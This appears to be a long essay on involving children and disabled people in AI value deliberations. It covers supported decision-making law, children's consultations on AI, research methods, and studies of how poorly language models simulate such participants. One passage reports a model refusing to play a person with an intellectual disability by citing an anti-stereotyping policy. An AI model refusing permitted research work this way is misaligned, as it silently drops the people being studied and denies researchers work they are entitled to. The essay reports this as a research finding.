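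AI can provide some of this support. Participants in Leike's scheme already use an AI assistant to look things up, and a similar assistant could rephrase a question in short sentences or read it aloud. *Mind, machine, and the law* (2026), an article on devices that connect to the brain, argues that such technology should enhance disabled people's own decisions rather than shift control to guardians or other third parties. By that standard, researchers could use a model to help a man with Down's syndrome state his opinion, but letting it answer for him because they find him too slow would be replacing him, not supporting him.

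### From best interests to will and preferences

When even good support doesn't reveal what a person wants, the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities says others must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences", not on the person's best interests. For a man who has never spoken, someone interpreting his wishes might consider which carers he relaxes with, what he pushes away, and what his sister has noticed over thirty years. This differs from substituted judgement, at least in emphasis, because it starts from what he expresses rather than what he would decide if he could reason about the matter.

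The committee limits this rule to adults. For disabled children, best interests remain a primary consideration, and their views are given due weight. The standard for a girl with a profound intellectual disability therefore changes when she turns eighteen, even if she has not changed. Until then, her proxy could argue that a bedroom monitor should record her because it would keep her safe, but afterwards the proxy has to ask whether anything she does suggests that she would accept it.

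English law takes a different approach, set out in section 4 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must consider all the relevant circumstances, including whether the person is likely to regain capacity. They must not base the decision merely on age, appearance, or a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. According to the Act's official notes, "best interests" is left undefined because the term has to cover so many kinds of decision. The person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values all count, according to *Freedom isn't free* (2026), an article on how the Act works in practice. This was a marked change from earlier law, which relied on professional opinion and gave little weight to what the person thought.

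The English test and the committee's often lead to the same answer, but they differ when someone clearly wants something that seems bad for him. For example, a man with moderate dementia might love talking to a companion chatbot and neglect his friends for it. Under the Act, his pleasure is one consideration, and a decision-maker may conclude that he would be better off without the chatbot. On the committee's view, his wishes come first. Others may step in to stop the chatbot from manipulating him, but not just because they think he is spending his time badly.

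### The dispute over the committee's reading

Many psychiatrists and lawyers think the committee has gone too far. Freeman, Kolappa and colleagues (2015), in *Reversing hard won victories in the name of human rights*, argued that the committee's reading threatens other rights of people with mental disabilities, including their rights to health, liberty and life. If nobody may ever decide for a person in a severe psychotic episode, that person may go without treatment or end up in prison. The World Psychiatric Association has asked the committee to reconsider. *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities* (2019) notes that the Human Rights Committee and the UN's subcommittee on the prevention of torture also disagree with the committee.

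Other critics accept much of the committee's aim but want to keep some substitute decisions. John Dawson, a law professor in New Zealand, would replace broad legal categories such as "mental disorder" with a test of whether a specific impairment affects a specific decision. He would let others decide for a person only in exceptional circumstances, with independent review. Donnelly (2016), in *Best Interests in the Mental Capacity Act*, wants English law to give more weight to a person's will and preferences and to offer more support, but denies that it can or should abolish all substitute decisions.

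The psychiatrist George Szmukler found the phrase "will and preferences" ambiguous. He takes a person's will to be their deep and fairly stable values, and their preferences to be what they want at the moment. The two usually agree. When they don't, he would generally follow the will, using an assessment of capacity to help decide whether a present preference reflects it. For the woman who guarded her privacy all her life and now enjoys a device that listens to her all day, this would probably mean removing the device. Defenders of the committee object that this brings back the capacity test the committee rejected. They would ask supporters to explain how they arrived at their interpretation, which opens the reasoning to challenge but doesn't determine which of her wishes to follow.

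Szmukler and Bach (2015), in *Mental health disabilities and human rights protections*, suggest first asking what the person's will and preferences are, then whether the decision is consistent with them. They would permit treatment without consent only if the person is not acting independently and is suffering significant harm, and all efforts at support have failed, so a diagnosis alone would not be enough.

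Supporters of the committee's reading have a good argument from equality. A speaker at the panel discussion reported in *Legal capacity, mental capacity and supported decision-making* (2019) pointed out that if restricting people who fail a capacity test really protected them, states should test everyone. States test mainly disabled people, which suggests prejudice. De Sabbata (2020), in *Dementia, Treatment Decisions, and the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons With Disabilities*, adds that critics of the committee's reading tend to forget how badly the older laws work.

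The equality argument is strong against a deliberation that gives disabled adults a special test, but weaker for people who have no discoverable view on the question. An interpreter then has little evidence except signs of comfort and distress, and someone judging the person's best interests would look at the same signs. The new standard may therefore change what the decision is called more than its content. *Giving substance to ‘the best interpretation of will and preferences’* (2019) notes that the committee wrote so generally that it neither settled the old controversies nor fully developed its own claims.

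The committee has since made its position stricter. *General comment No. 1* originally defined substitute decision-making by three features joined by "and": the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will, and the decision-maker follows objective best interests. A 2018 correction replaced "and" with "or", so any one feature is now enough. *CRPD corrections and updates*, on the website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, described this step as unusual. A court-appointed guardian who follows a person's wishes would not have met the old definition but meets the new one. By analogy, a designer who assigns proxies to disabled adults against their will cannot answer the committee's objection merely by showing that the proxies are accurate.

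The committee has since kept to this position. In its findings on Finland, collected by the International Disability Alliance (2025), it criticised the large number of disabled people still under guardianship despite reforms. The World Health Organization has moved in the same direction. In its 2006 guidance on mental health law, it accepted substitute decisions for people who lacked capacity, but in its 2023 guidance it presumes that everyone has legal capacity (*Paradigm shifts in mental health legislation*, 2026).

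In England, researchers are still looking for a compromise. *Support for decision-making guidance in England* (2025) reports that the law professor Peter Bartlett suggested that a representative who takes over when a person loses capacity might be within the spirit of the convention, although not the committee's reading of it. It also cites Harding and Taşcıoğlu, who found that assessing capacity one decision at a time encourages others to take over the more complex decisions. Questions about an AI system's values are often complex, so a designer who tests capacity separately for each question may give disabled people a say over a care robot's voice but not over whom it reports to.

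## Asking children and disabled people before simulating them

A language model can imitate a group of people only if somebody has recorded what they think. Adults leave plenty of material, but much of the writing about six-year-olds, or about people who barely speak, comes from parents, teachers and doctors. A designer who wants to simulate these groups should therefore ask them first. Their answers may be quite unlike what an adult would guess.

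### Children who would save the dogs

In two studies with 622 participants, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues asked children aged five to nine and adults whom to save from two sinking boats. One boat carried people and the other carried dogs or pigs, in varying numbers. *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do* (2021) reports that children often saved several dogs over one person, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They cared less about pigs, but most still saved ten pigs over one person. Most adults would save one person over even a hundred animals.

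If a rescue robot had to choose between saving a person and saving some dogs, a panel of adults would probably tell it to save the person, while seven-year-olds might choose the dogs. Before adding the children's answers to a simulation, the designer has to decide whether they reflect a perspective that should count or a stage that children outgrow.

Children do outgrow some moral views for good reasons. In the 1930s Jean Piaget found that young children often thought a boy who broke fifteen cups by accident was naughtier than one who broke a single cup while stealing jam. They later learn to consider what someone meant to do, and few people would want an AI system that judged people without considering their intentions. The children in the boat study may also have overlooked something, since a five-year-old may not think of the family waiting for the drowning man.

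But people also pick up the habits of their society as they grow up, so their later views aren't always better. Wilks and colleagues suspect that people acquire the strong preference for humans socially. McGuire, Palmer and Faber (2022), in *The Development of Speciesism*, surveyed 479 people in England and found that children aged 9 to 11 distinguished less than adults between how farm animals and people should be treated. Adults who eat pork have a motive to believe that pigs matter little, and so do children who eat it, once they learn that it comes from pigs.

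Researchers can learn more by asking a child why she chose her answer. If a girl changes her answer when somebody mentions the man's family, she had missed something. If she still picks the dogs over the man, and adults can only reply that people are people, nobody has shown that she made a mistake. Her answer should then count as a perspective, at least until someone can identify an error behind it, just as adults keep their say when they can't defend their views.

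### Recruitment and consent

The children and disabled adults who are easiest to recruit already sit on school councils and advisory panels. Researchers will hear a wider range of views if they draw names from a whole class and visit special schools, day centres and care homes. They should ask how staff chose the people they introduce, because a manager trying to help may pick the most articulate people. Some people will need transport or a paid support worker to attend.

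Consent is permission from someone who is legally able to give it. Assent is the agreement of someone who isn't, such as a seven-year-old whose father has signed the form. Researchers need both the parent's consent and the child's assent, and they should treat a child who wanders off to the sandpit as having withdrawn. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act applies a similar rule to research with adults who cannot consent. Researchers must consult someone who cares about the person and, with narrow exceptions, stop doing anything the person appears to object to, even if the person only pushes the paper away.

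Agreeing to join a discussion is different from agreeing to let a company train a model on what you said there. In Children's Parliament's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2024), 8- to 12-year-olds call on companies to ask children before training AI systems on their data. One child in Stirling said that "children should decide if they want their voices in datasets". Another thought it would be "weird" if an AI sounded exactly like a child.

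Researchers should ask separately for permission to hold the discussion, to keep a recording and to train a simulated participant on it. A short demonstration would help, in which the child hears a model pretend to be a child. Researchers should also explain that removing one child's words from a trained model usually means retraining it. Otherwise they may promise a right to withdraw that they can't honour.

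### Questions that people can answer

Children often answer questions that make no sense. In *On Asking Children Bizarre Questions* (1980), Hughes and Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds whether milk is bigger than water, and most answered. In *Do Children Try to Answer Nonsensical Questions?* (2000), Waterman, Blades and Spencer found that young children did this mainly with yes-or-no questions, and usually admitted they didn't know when the question was open.

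How researchers ask matters a great deal for AI values, because the questions are so abstract. If they ask a six-year-old whether a chatbot should be honest, she will say yes, and they will have learned almost nothing. They could instead use toys to act out a scene in which Gran has baked a horrible cake and asks the robot if it's nice, then ask the child what the robot should say. The child may still misunderstand, but she can now say something the researchers did not expect.

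Adults with intellectual disabilities may also say yes to please the questioner or to hide their confusion. *When in Doubt, Say Yes* (Sigelman, Budd and colleagues, 1981) found that many interviewees agreed with two statements that contradicted each other. One remedy is to offer a choice between two pictures, then swap their positions and ask again on another day. If someone always picks the picture on the right, they are choosing out of habit and their answers don't reveal their views.

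Easy-read text uses short sentences, common words and a picture beside each idea. It is hard to write a question this way without slanting it. For example, a company that wants to know whether developers should publish their models' weights might ask, "Should a company share its computer brain with everyone?" This is easy to read, but "share" makes publishing the weights sound kind, and the question leaves out the danger. A better version would describe one person who could use the model to do good and another who could use it to do harm. People with intellectual disabilities should test the text before the session, since they will notice problems the author can't see.

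People who find it hard to speak can use picture systems such as Talking Mats, in which they place pictures of topics on a mat under symbols for good, bad or unsure. *The Effectiveness of the Talking Mats Framework in Helping People with Dementia to Express Their Views on Well-being* (Murphy, Gray and colleagues, 2010) tested the mats with 31 people at different stages of dementia and found that they communicated better with the mats than in ordinary or structured conversation. But where someone places a picture doesn't necessarily show why. A woman who puts the care robot under "bad" may dislike being watched, or she may dislike the drawing. People can also choose only from pictures that someone has prepared. Speech devices have a similar limit, so somebody should add words such as "secret" and "company" before the discussion begins.

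A supporter can reword a question, point out that the person looks tired, or explain that a certain sound means no. But a supporter can also start answering for the person without realising it. In facilitated communication, a helper holds the hand or arm of someone who cannot speak while that person types. Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested 12 people in *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), sometimes showing the helper and the typist different pictures. The typist never correctly named a picture that the helper hadn't seen, and some answers named the helper's picture instead. The helpers had believed that the words were not their own.

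A designer should therefore treat typed sentences obtained this way as the helper's words. With other kinds of support, the supporter can sit where they can't see the options and give their own opinion afterwards. Sometimes the supporter should leave the room, because a 14-year-old, for example, may not want to discuss her private chatbot conversations in front of her mother.

Researchers also need a record of how they obtained each view. It should include the exact question, the pictures and aids offered, who was present, what the person said or did, and who interpreted it. For a man who has never spoken, "Turned away from the speaker on three of four visits; his sister thinks the voice is too loud" is a better entry than "Dislikes voice assistants" because later readers can disagree with his sister's interpretation. If a model's training data contains only the shorter entry, nobody can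 separate the man's behaviour from somebody's guess about it.

### A group discussion among people with intellectual disabilities

These methods also work in groups. In *Using Nominal Group Technique to Investigate the Views of People with Intellectual Disabilities on End-of-life Care Provision*, Tuffrey-Wijne, Bernal and colleagues (2007) brought together 14 people with intellectual disabilities, in three groups, to discuss end-of-life care. In a nominal group, everyone first thinks of their own ideas. They then take turns sharing them, so quiet participants can speak without having to interrupt anyone. The group discusses the ideas, and then each person ranks them.

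The researchers showed participants a picture of Veronica, a terminally ill woman with an intellectual disability, and asked what people could do to help her, rather than asking for opinions on palliative care policy. The participants gave high priority to involving Veronica in her own care and having her family and friends there. They also wanted people to offer her things to do and keep her physically comfortable.

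Fourteen people can't represent everyone with an intellectual disability, and this method leaves out anyone who can't follow a picture story. The exercise wasn't about AI values, but it could be adapted quite easily. For example, Veronica might live with a care robot that reports her skipped meals to her daughter, and the group could discuss what the robot should do.

### What children have asked for

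Several organisations have already asked children about AI, but in September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, still described children as "often the last to be asked for their views". According to Global Issues' *'Ask us first'* (2026), his office and its partners had surveyed more than 1,000 children in 49 countries. The children worried about fake images, the misuse of personal data, and AI replacing friends, teachers or therapists, and they wanted adults to hear them before making decisions. The survey averaged only about 20 children per country, so it is better evidence of shared worries than of differences between countries.

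The Scottish AI Alliance paid for one of the most thorough projects. Between April 2023 and March 2024, Children's Parliament, a Scottish charity, worked with 93 children aged 8 to 12 at schools in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Shetland and a village near Stirling. Most had taken part in an earlier stage, so they had time to learn about AI and settle on topics. The children attended workshops with people who work on AI and completed activity packs with their teachers. Three children from each school became "Investigators", who collected the views of the other 81 and presented them at the Scottish AI Summit.

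The children produced 12 calls to action, three on each of four themes. On fairness, they asked for a say in the design of AI and argued that systems made only by adults "won't understand children". On safety, they wanted limits on the data companies collect and clearer information for children. They said AI in schools should support teachers without replacing them and take account of neurodivergent pupils. They also wanted schools to teach children and teachers about AI.

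Workshop participants expressed more detailed views than the slogans suggest. In Stirling, medical researchers wanted to use videos of children to develop an AI system that could help diagnose seizures in infants. Some children were happy to share their data if it helped other people, but some worried about people seeing their bodies. The group preferred avatars or moving stick figures to real footage. A simulation that represented participants only as valuing privacy would miss this compromise.

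The Alan Turing Institute, which paid for the first stage of the Scottish project, later surveyed about 780 children aged 8 to 12 and held workshops with 40 children aged 9 to 11 in two Scottish schools. Mhairi Aitken, a researcher at the institute, said that about 22% of the surveyed children used generative AI (Digital Watch, *Elevating Children's Voices in AI Design*, 2025). Children with additional learning needs were more likely to use it to communicate. Most children chose ordinary art materials over AI tools when the researchers offered both. Some children of colour were upset when AI-generated pictures included nobody like them, and stopped using the tool. These are reactions to a product more than demands, but designers can learn things from them that a child might never think to list.

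In November 2026, young advisers to the Children's Law Centre, a children's rights charity in Northern Ireland, responded to the government's draft AI strategy, which had not mentioned children. Their response, *Young People's Voices* (2026), draws on focus groups and surveys of a small sample, mostly from the charity's panel of 14- to 17-year-olds. Several participants used AI for homework or budgeting but felt uneasy about it, and two survey respondents didn't use it at all. Participants disagreed enough that any single "teenage view" would be misleading. The young people asked the government to be open about AI's harms, involve children continually and invest in public services.

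The youngest children in the boat study were five, but the Scottish project and the Turing Institute's survey started at eight, and the Northern Irish panel at 14. A designer who uses these exercises to simulate a six-year-old will have to guess the views that adults find hardest to predict.

### The UK consultation and the missing answer on labels

The largest exercise had the same gap. In *Growing up in the online world* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 116,211 responses to its consultation on social media, phones and chatbots. About 14,000 came from children and young people. Of these, 9,017 belonged to a nationally representative panel and 5,113 chose to fill in an open survey, though a few may have done both.

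The UK government opened its survey for children and young people to ages 10 to 21, and the panel covered the same ages. Some of the "14,000 children" in DSIT's progress statement of June 2026 were therefore adults. The statement also reports 74% support for restricting chatbots' features, attributing it to "young people (16-21)" in one place and to "children" in another. Anyone who trained a simulated ten-year-old on that figure would be using the opinions of people aged 16 to 21.

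*Children's wellbeing online* (2026), a summary by Savanta, the company that ran the surveys, also describes seven events at which young people debated and wrote proposals. Total attendance was 250, with ages ranging from 10 to 18, but only three events, with 48 participants between them, included anyone under 13. Young people helped design and lead the events. They repeatedly raised AI unprompted, and their most consistent practical demand was a law requiring labels on AI-generated content.

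Illingworth (2026) pointed out in *The UK Government Asked 14,000 Children About AI. It Ignored Their Answer* that the government's response does not mention labels. None of the 23 speakers in an October House of Lords debate called for them either. The title exaggerates the size of the demand, which came from the seven events, not the 14,000 survey responses. But the main criticism is correct. In its July response, DSIT promises lessons about deepfakes and mandatory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots, but neither accepts nor rejects labelling.

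In March, two weeks after the consultation opened, the technology secretary promised a taskforce on best practice for labelling AI content, with an interim report due in the autumn (UK Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress*, 2026). A junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, repeated the promise to Parliament in June (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Best practice is weaker than the law the young people wanted, and the response to their consultation did not mention the taskforce, though it could have done so in one sentence.

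The government did respond to young people's views on social media. It decided to ban companies from offering social media to under-16s, although only 29% of young people on the panel supported a full ban and 48% wanted under-16s to have access to some platforms. DSIT acknowledged the disagreement and said it had considered children's views but thought a "reset" was needed. People can dispute that reason, but the government gave young people no answer at all on labels, where it might have partly agreed with them.

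It presented the parents' views less carefully. In the foreword, the minister says that nine in ten parents backed a ban. That figure comes from parents who chose to respond, whereas Savanta found that 76% of parents on the representative panel supported a minimum age of 16. Most parents still favoured a limit, but the difference matters to anyone using such figures to decide how a simulated parent should vote.

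### How consultation becomes tokenism

In *Children's Participation* (1992), the psychologist Roger Hart described tokenism as seeming to give children a voice while leaving them little choice about the subject or how to discuss it. In his example, adults pick charming, articulate children for a panel, barely prepare them, and present them as speaking for other children whom the panelists never consulted.

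Children's Parliament avoided most of this. It looked for Investigators who were enthusiastic about the subject and would benefit from taking part, so the 12 were not typical, but they also had to convey the views of 81 others. A designer who used only their summit speeches would lose that advantage, because the activity packs and workshop notes include more from the children who hesitated, changed their minds or disliked the whole subject. In Northern Ireland, one participant had already researched AI, and staff wrote the final submission. Both facts belong in the record, because a model could otherwise learn one well-read teenager's opinions, as worded by an adult, as the views of young people in general.

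Adults also shape the answers by choosing the questions. The Children's Law Centre organised its discussions around the themes of the draft strategy. This is sensible if the aim is to respond to the strategy, but it leaves less room for a teenager who thinks the strategy is about the wrong things. Researchers can reserve part of each session for questions that the participants choose, and let them help interpret the results. In a global consultation by 5Rights Foundation (2026), children helped analyse the answers and develop the recommendations.

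Even a well-run discussion achieves little if nobody uses its results. After the Stirling workshop, the medical researchers asked the young Investigators to comment on a text explaining the proposed seizure system to children, and one researcher said the team was using the children's views to design current and upcoming AI research. The researchers could act quickly because those who had listened to the children were also building the system.

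## Building a simulated child or disabled participant

Researchers who have recorded the views of some children or disabled people may want a model to simulate how similar people would answer questions nobody has asked. Such a model is useful only if it has fidelity, meaning that its answers roughly match those the real person or group would give. A model can imitate a six-year-old's short sentences and simple words but still produce the judgements an adult would make. Researchers have studied style of speech more than judgement because it is easier to check, but a deliberation about values depends on judgement.

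### What the model has to go on

The easiest method is a prompt that names an age or a diagnosis. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a safety test for chatbots, instructs a model to play a child aged 7 to 11. The model should write one to three sentences at a time, sound curious, confused or embarrassed when appropriate, and not sound like a lawyer. These instructions cover only how the child talks, so the child's opinions have to come from the model's training data, and therefore mostly from adults.

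A designer can add a profile based on developmental research. For *SproutBench* (2025), another safety test, researchers read the literature, consulted child psychologists and wrote profiles for ages 0–6, 7–12 and 13–18. The youngest group includes both newborns and children who are learning to read. A narrower profile can list what a child of a certain age knows, gets wrong and cannot yet do. Other people can then see and correct the designer's assumptions, but the profile still describes a typical child, not a particular one.

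The third method gives the model a real person's words. In *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (Chiappone, Marocco and Milano, 2026), 26 Italian adults answered 29 open questions in writing. Two models read each person's answers and filled in four questionnaires on autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as that person. Both did better than random guessing, which is easy to beat, and their answers came close to the person's own on three of the four questionnaires. But these participants could type about themselves for half an hour. A six-year-old or a man who barely speaks can't do that, so the nearest equivalent for them is recordings and notes on what they did.

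A simulated child built from a real child's recordings may still not resemble that child. *TD-DPO* (2026), a study of conversations with autistic children, built each simulated child from all the recorded dialogue of one real child. A clinician then rated whether the replies fitted the characteristics of autism. A reply typical of autistic children could pass that check even if the real child would never have said it.

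*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that a model called HER-32B sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing a policy against stereotyping vulnerable groups. If the designer's software skips these failed runs, people with intellectual disabilities will be missing from the simulation even though no one decided to exclude them.

### Sounding like a child

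Models can imitate a young child for one reply but get worse as the conversation goes on. *Benchmarking LLMs for Mimicking Child-Caregiver Language in Interaction* (Liu and Fourtassi, 2024) used 40 real conversations with children aged two to five from CHILDES, a public archive of children's speech. When GPT-4o and Llama 3 answered a single remark from a real parent, their sentences grew longer and more abstract with the child's stated age, much as real children's do. When one copy of a model played the parent and another played the child, the child's sentences became too long and complex, even with an explicit limit on their length.

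The simulated child's replies also stayed closer in meaning to the parent's last remark than real children's do. A real three-year-old who is asked about lunch may talk about a digger instead. One of the best reasons to include children is that they may bring up something the adults hadn't considered, and a simulated child who always keeps to the adults' subject will never do that.

*Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026) found a similar gap between words and grammar. A widely available set of AI-written dialogues matches real conversation in vocabulary but is much tidier than real speech, which is full of fragments and unfinished sentences.

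*Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) presents ChildSafe, a safety test that simulates four age groups: 6–8, 9–11, 12–14 and 15–17. The researchers limited each group's vocabulary and reply length, and made the younger groups' output more random as a stand-in for young children's more variable behaviour. They compared the youngest and oldest groups with transcripts of real children's speech from the CHILDES database, and found no statistically significant difference in sentence length, variety of words or grammatical complexity. For example, average utterance length was 4.2 for the simulated six- to eight-year-olds and 4.1 for real ones.

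These checks are fairly weak. A test can miss a real difference, especially with little data, and Liu and Fourtassi stopped at age five because they found too few older children in CHILDES for a robust analysis. Murali and colleagues claim only that their agents' language is plausible and that experts can tell the age groups apart. They say they don't claim the agents replicate real children, because checking this would take large collections of conversations between children and AI systems, which don't yet exist.

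The tested chatbots scored 0.715 out of 1 for safety with the youngest group and 0.797 with the group aged 9–11. Plausible childlike messages are enough for this kind of test, because a bad answer is a real fault even if no child ever sent the message. In a deliberation, however, the message itself is supposed to be evidence of what children think.

### Knowing more than a child would

Early results on simulating children's reasoning were encouraging. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities to fit the persona they simulate* (2024), Milička, Marklová and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play children aged one to six in false-belief tasks. In one task, somebody moves an object while its owner is away, and the child is asked where the owner will look for it. Most three-year-olds point to the new place because they don't yet understand that the owner has a mistaken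 belief. The models' answers became more accurate as the stated age rose, roughly as children's do, although GPT-4 was sometimes too accurate for the age it was playing. But psychologists have written about these tasks for decades, so the models had probably learned at what age children pass them.

Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, examined a harder case, in which a model has to keep making a child's mistake while an adult asks about it. Teachers practised with three simulated pupils, each with a written profile. Cecilia, in first grade, adds by drawing circles and counting. Raphael, in third grade, subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so he thinks 325 − 74 is 351. Caleb, in fifth grade, identifies a white powder by checking all five of its properties, and doesn't realise that fewer might be enough.

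The simulated Raphael was supposed to subtract the smaller digit from the larger in every column. When a teacher asked him how many apples would be left if she took 30 from 325, he should have said 315, but he gave the correct answer, 295. In another conversation he explained that this habit was his mistake, something a child still making it could not do.

The researchers studied 130 transcripts containing 3,339 utterances by the simulated pupils. Human annotators had marked 488 of these as departures from the profile. Four AI models sorted the departures into types, and people settled cases where the models disagreed. In Cecilia's conversations, 36.5% of departures involved knowledge or methods the pupil shouldn't have had, compared with 66.9% in Raphael's and 55.4% in Caleb's. Another 8% to 12% showed inappropriate self-awareness, such as noticing the mistake or learning from the teacher.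 Over-competence was therefore the main problem for the two older pupils but made up less than half of Cecilia's departures.

These figures don't show how often over-competence happens, because Xu and colleagues chose only transcripts that contained at least one departure. They also measure how well the models followed a written profile, not how well they resembled real pupils, so a model that perfectly followed an inaccurate profile would still misrepresent third-graders.

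The researchers then took moments when Raphael or Caleb had shown too much knowledge and tested whether the same questions would make other models do so. They asked each question in four ways: alone, with the earlier conversation pasted into the instructions, with the conversation replayed turn by turn, and with the model writing the pupil's earlier replies afresh. The table shows the share of replies from GPT-5.3-chat, which had originally played both pupils, that broke the profile.

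| How the model received the question | Raphael (subtraction) | Caleb (mystery powder) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| Conversation in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| Original conversation replayed | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| Conversation generated afresh | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Most of the other models also did worse in conversation. A designer who tests a simulated child only with single questions may therefore approve one that fails in a deliberation, which is a long conversation.

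More capable models generally broke the profile less often, so over-competence may decline as models improve. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When Xu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off and with reasoning effort set to high, high effort slightly reduced failures on single questions but slightly increased them in conversation. The study doesn't establish why. These small differences may not be meaningful, because AI models judged most of the replies, and people who rechecked about 200 of them agreed with the models 81% of the time.

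In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the underlying difficulty the "competence paradox", because a model with broad knowledge has to behave like someone who lacks it. They propose specifying exactly what the learner knows and how that knowledge changes, but they haven't tested this.

Over-competence is harder to notice in a discussion of values, where responses can't be checked against an answer key. Suppose a simulated eight-year-old says that a chatbot should keep children's secrets unless somebody is at risk of serious harm. Few eight-year-olds would put it like that, because it is a rule from adult safeguarding policy, but the other participants may think the child is wise. Over-competence can therefore change the result without anyone having chosen it, unlike deliberate idealisation.

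Forbidding the simulated child to learn won't solve this. Xu and colleagues counted learning as a failure because the exercise required the pupils to keep their misconceptions, but a real child in a deliberation may learn a good deal. To simulate this learning, researchers need to know how much children of the same age change their minds after an explanation, which they can find out only by questioning real children before and after the explanation.

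### Judging like a child

No published study appears to have put the same moral questions to simulated and real children and compared their answers. Liu and Fourtassi measured language, as did Murali and colleagues when they compared their agents with real children. Milička and colleagues tested reasoning about beliefs, and Xu and colleagues tested arithmetic and science. A company that claims its simulated seven-year-olds share the values of real ones therefore appears to have no published research to support the claim.

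Researchers would learn more by testing a simulated child on new dilemmas about AI than by reusing the study in which children often chose to save several dogs over one person. That study's results have been public since 2021 and may be in the model's training data, so a simulated child that saves the dogs may be repeating the published finding. Real children's answers to the new dilemmas would need to stay private until the test is over.

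Researchers should compare simulated and real children's reasons as well as their choices. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of adults (867 people in all) about a doctor who either stays silent about fraudulent billing or reports it. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but rated whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did.

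In a vote, a simulated child only has to make the choices a real child would make, but in a deliberation it also has to give the same reasons, because other participants respond to them. A real child may choose to save dogs over a man because the dogs look frightened, while a simulated child may make the same choice because all suffering counts equally. The other participants could answer the real child by pointing out that the man is frightened too, but that reply wouldn't persuade the simulated one.

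### Cheerful and articulate disabled personas

Simulated disabled people tend to be happier and more eloquent than real ones. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed ten caregivers and professionals Persona-L, a system that draws on public accounts to create characters with Down's syndrome. The interviewees thought much of the information was accurate, such as the use of picture schedules and checklists. But the characters gave long, polished answers and were constantly cheerful. One interviewee complained that "everything has an exclamation point", and another said a simulated 12-year-old sounded like someone applying for a job.

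The interviewees objected that the characters had no bad days, not that they were cheerful. A simulated participant who is never annoyed won't complain about a care robot, so the designer may conclude that people with Down's syndrome have no complaints.

The researchers had also built a detector that flagged stereotyped sentences. It did almost perfectly on Down's syndrome stereotypes in a test with a few dozen examples, but the caregivers mainly complained about the tone of whole conversations. A filter that checks one sentence at a time will miss that problem, because each cheerful sentence is harmless alone.

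Caregivers have preconceptions too. One said that only a very high-functioning person with Down's syndrome could be a waiter. Some people with Down's syndrome do work as waiters and might have disagreed, but Wu and colleagues didn't interview anyone with the condition. Their findings are good evidence that the characters sounded wrong to people who know the condition well, but weaker evidence of what people with Down's syndrome would want a character to say.

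*Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher, 2026) compared 1,080 simulated social media posts with about 1,250 Reddit posts by disabled people. Three language models each wrote 360 of the simulated posts as a person with a disability, autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy or depression. Software that scores the tone of a text rated at least 96% of each model's posts as positive, but rated 53% of the real posts as negative. It rated 359 of GPT-4o-mini's 360 posts as positive, although 60 of them were written as a person with depression.

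Reddit isn't a fair sample of disabled people's lives. People often post there when something has gone wrong, and one of the six forums was for people with depression. The models were also fairly old, and no prompt asked for a person with an intellectual disability. Even so, the difference in subject matter is worrying. Words such as "pain", "doctor", "job" and "unemployed" were more typical of the real posts, and "journey", "community" and "inclusion" were more typical of the simulated ones. If participants had to divide a budget for AI projects, the simulated ones would probably ask for a friendlier community when many real ones wanted help with pain or finding work.

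Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) identified three distortions that help explain these results. According to Chiappone and colleagues' summary, models given only a group label tend to describe the group as outsiders see it, understate the differences between its members, and reduce people to fixed stereotypes. A simulated blind woman may therefore say what sighted people imagine blindness is like. Running the simulation a hundred times doesn't correct this, because every run draws on the same outsiders' descriptions.

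Labelling a simulated participant as disabled sometimes changes very little about what it says. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) reports that most of the models tested wrote nearly the same text whether they were playing an autistic or a non-autistic person. If a designer used one of these models, the participant labelled autistic would add almost nothing to what the other participants contributed.

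### More detail about the person

The obvious remedy is to give the model more information about the person. In a study by Park and colleagues, models given two-hour interviews with about 1,000 adults reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the adults themselves did two weeks later. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) argues that scores like this overstate how well models imitate individuals. On many questions most people give similar answers, so a model can score well by predicting the average answer for everyone.

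To separate the average from the individual, Ahn and colleagues split each answer into parts. In symbols,

$$y_{pi} = \mu_i + a_p + b_{pi} + e_{pi}$$

where *y* is person *p*'s answer to question *i*, and μ is the average answer to that question. The term *a* is the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others, *b* is their lasting view on this particular question, and *e* is noise that changes from one day to another. For example, a woman might trust technology slightly more than most people (*a*) but strongly dislike chatbots that pretend to be human (*b*).

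They could estimate these parts because about 2,000 people in one dataset had answered some questions twice, roughly four weeks apart. Of the variation around the average answers, *a* accounted for 6.4%, *b* for 54.8% and noise for the rest. Given a description of each person, the model recovered about a third of *a* but only a tenth of *b*. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of *b*. In all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, predicting the average answer for everybody beat the model's predictions.

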